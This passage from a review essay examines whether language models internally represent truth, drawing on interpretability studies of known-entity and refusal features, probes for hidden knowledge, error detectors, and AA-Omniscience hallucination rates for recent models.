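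These features affected whether the model answered. Gemma 2 2B normally declined some of 100 questions about unknown names. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model declined almost all of them, as well as a question about a famous player. When they removed that feature's direction from the weights, the model declined far fewer of the 100 questions. Strengthening the known-name feature made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

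The autoencoders were trained on the pretrained version of Gemma, but the features controlled refusals in the post-trained version. Pretraining therefore seems to produce the signal, and post-training seems to connect it to refusal.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, and features for known names suppress this default. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes a test with an invented person, Michael Batkin. Claude declined to answer questions about him until the researchers added a signal of familiarity, and then it began to hallucinate. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, Claude can also hallucinate without intervention when it recognises a name but lacks the particular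 fact.

The signal responds to the subject of a question rather than to the truth of a particular answer. Recognising Barack Obama's name makes a model more likely to answer a question about his birthplace, whether it is about to write the correct answer, "Honolulu", or a wrong one, "Chicago".

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) gives a reason to expect a clearer signal for refusal than for truth. Refusing is something a model does, and the hidden state just before the answer produces the refusal, so the model must encode its decision to refuse. But correctness is a relation between an answer and the world, and a model can write an answer without representing that relation.

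The claim about refusal is almost true by definition, since the last hidden state determines the first word of the reply. In Qwen3-1.7B, the refusal direction mainly encoded the word "As", which began refusals such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". When Kazei pushed the model towards refusal on 30 questions it had answered wrongly, 97% of its replies opened with refusal words, but only 30% were refusals. Forcing the model to begin with those words, without changing its hidden state, produced about the same share of refusals. Pushing it away from refusal turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers, so the refusals had not been blocking correct answers.

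Some models seem to encode whether their answers are correct. Kazei trained probes to predict whether a model's answer would be right, and compared them with predictions based only on the question. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the probes were more accurate than the question-only predictions by 4.4 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, 5.8 for Qwen3-4B and 24.9 for Llama 3.2 3B. Size can't explain Llama's larger gain, because Llama is smaller than Qwen3-4B.

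Post-training might explain it. Llama's developers tested its factual knowledge and trained it to decline questions that it had answered confidently but wrongly. Gemma 2's developers also included training examples that encouraged refusals, but Kazei found nothing like Llama's testing stage in the published reports on Gemma 2 and Qwen3. If that training strengthened the signal, better feedback about truth helped produce a better representation of it, as Millière and Buckner's account would suggest. But three model families are too few to establish this. Post-training may also determine whether a model answers or declines by default when it lacks the answer. On questions about events after its training data ended, Llama declined 97.5% of those it failed to answer correctly, compared with about a third for Qwen3-1.7B, although their overall accuracy was nearly the same.

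A signal of ignorance also misses errors that a model makes consistently. In a separate experiment on PopQA, Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards "unknown". Steering made models decline 18 to 44 percentage points more often when they had repeated their wrong answer at most twice in five further attempts, but only 2 to 5 points more often when they had repeated it at least four times. Where at least one of the five attempts had been right, steering corrected only 3% to 11% of the wrong answers, about as many as a random push of the same size (6% to 9%).

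### Hidden knowledge

A model may also contain facts that it fails to state. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested this with about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They drew 1,000 answers to each question from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and added the correct answer if it was missing. They then paired every correct answer with every wrong one and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. The score can come from the model's output, such as the probability of the answer, or from a probe on its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if the probe does better than every output-based score.

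For example, they asked Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. The model gave a probability of 76% to "BMW", which makes an engine with the same code. The candidates were two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, so there were eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The model's probabilities ranked three pairs correctly. Asking the model whether each answer was true raised this to five, and the probe ranked all eight correctly. "Volvo Buses" did not appear in the 1,000 sampled answers.

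On average, the probe's score was 40% higher than the best output-based score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. This knowledge is hard to use. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the researchers also added the correct answers missing from the samples, accuracy reached 32.0%.

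Recognising a correct answer is easier than producing one, so "hidden knowledge" here is a limited kind of knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues also trained the probe on other questions of the same four types, so it may have learned something general about such questions, such as that a manufacturer's name often appears in the name of its product.

How much hidden knowledge a study finds also depends on which output-based score it uses for comparison. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, reported that a direction computed from 50 labelled questions chose correct answers more often than the models' own probabilities did, by up to 32 percentage points on tests of science and general knowledge. But they compared it with only one output-based score, the average probability of an answer's tokens. In the experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, asking the model whether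 an answer was true always worked better than using the answer's probability, so a stronger comparison might have reduced the advantage. The direction also gave no advantage when a model wrote its own answers to trivia questions. Using it to choose among five of them gave an accuracy of 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for the model's usual single answer. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the format of the model's own answers, which were longer and more varied than those used to compute the direction.

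The largest gains came on TruthfulQA, where the most probable answer is often a myth. A direction computed from TruthfulQA questions improved accuracy on that test by 38 to 52 points, but one computed from science questions improved it by only 5 to 13. So the TruthfulQA direction may partly capture features of correct TruthfulQA answers, such as caution, rather than a general distinction between truth and myth.

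Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much hidden states add to an error detector that already uses the question, the answer's wording, the token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers. Adding hidden states raised the detector's AUROC by about 0.039 on multiple-choice questions, but by only about 0.004 when models had to write the identifiers of known cybersecurity threats. The identifier task left little room for improvement, because for one model the identifiers alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. A detector can learn which identifiers are fake without any information about the model's confidence, so the small gain does not show that hidden states contain little information about errors.

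A broader comparison, *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026), found that controlling for the confidence visible in the output removed an average of 60.3% of the probes' signal across 14 models. The remaining two fifths leaves more room for hidden information.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Gekhman and colleagues compared different answers to the same question, while an error detector has to judge one answer to each of many questions. They also compared their probe with only one output-based score at a time, and a combination of scores might have come closer to the probe's performance. Hidden states seem to contain some extra information about correctness, but much of what a probe finds is also available from the output. The amount of extra information varies greatly between models, so results from one model may not generalise to others.

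It is also uncertain whether the extra information is about truth. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a probe on whether Qwen2.5-7B's first answers were correct, then applied it unchanged as the conversations continued. The probe's score rose when the model switched to the correct answer, but also when the model repeated a wrong one. The probe therefore seemed to detect that the model had settled on an answer. Of the six models tested, only this one clearly showed the pattern on questions not used to train the probe. Tran also describes an experiment by Kumaran in which a model's stated confidence was a better predictor of whether it would later give or withhold an answer than of whether the answer was right.

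### Current error rates

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 13 billion parameters. Outsiders can't inspect the hidden states of the best commercial models, but they can measure how often those models answer when they should decline.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, wrote 6,000 difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models have to answer from memory, without a web search, and the prompt tells them that declining is better than giving a wrong answer. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and a partly correct answer or a refusal earns nothing. The test reports two main figures besides accuracy:

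net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + declined)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer on the questions it doesn't get right, so it isn't the share of all its answers that are wrong.

In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference, 12%, is the share of questions it answered wrongly. It did not correctly answer 21% of the questions, so its hallucination rate was 12/21, or about 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the exact rate could be between 51% and 63%.

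Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of only 4%. Its accuracy must have been lower than Fable's, because the three highest net scores (67, 65 and 64) all belonged to versions of Fable 5.2. If Gemini answered A% of the questions correctly, it answered 4% of the rest wrongly, for a net score of 1.04A − 4. That score was at most 64, so A was at most about 66. Gemini therefore declined or only partly answered at least about a third of the questions.

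The table compares these results with two from the test's launch in November 2025. The shares of wrong answers and the two Claude models' hallucination rates are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, 2025 | 36% | 31% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, 2026 | 79% | 12% | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, 2026 | at most 66% | 1–4% | 4% |

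Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score at launch, 4.8. Fable gives far fewer wrong answers, but only because it knows more. When it lacks the right answer, it is no more likely to decline than Opus was. Gemini 4 Carbon is a real improvement in abstention, since even Claude 4.5 Haiku, which Jackson and colleagues singled out in 2025 for its low rate, was at 26%. The comparison across years is approximate because the new version of the test dropped questions that had become too easy.

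A model's hallucination rate is not enough to judge it by. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a rate of 8%, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Declining every question would also give a net score of zero, which would have ranked fourth among the 36 models tested in 2025. A high rate can result from sensible choices. Losing one point for a mistake corresponds to a confidence target of 50%, so a model that is 60% sure should answer. On ten such questions, it would get about six right and four wrong, gaining two points, but its hallucination rate on them would be 100%.

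Nothing public suggests that Gemini 4 Carbon has a separate unit for each proposition, yet it rarely gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. This is evidence against Mácha's claim that models can't overcome hallucination without representing propositions. But a familiarity signal can stop a model from inventing Wilson Brown's birthday without marking any date as true or false, so Mácha could still be right about what models fail to represent.

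The incentive account fits better, since rewarding abstention is a known way to get this behaviour from existing models. It would also explain why Fable, which has more knowledge, declines less readily, as its developers may have valued attempted answers more. This is a guess, because neither company's score shows how it trained its model. The test also includes an instruction to decline when unsure, so the models could give wrong answers more often in ordinary use.

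The experiments only partly support the view that models already represent propositions. Some internal signals influence answers, but the best understood ones concern whether a name is familiar or whether the model is about to refuse. The same signals are evidence against the strongest form of the view that text prediction has no relation to truth, including Broersen's claim that a chatbot's knowledge can't guide its behaviour. What Gemma can recall about a player affects whether it answers a question about him. However, this gives little protection against a common myth, because the subject is familiar and the model may give the same wrong answer every time.
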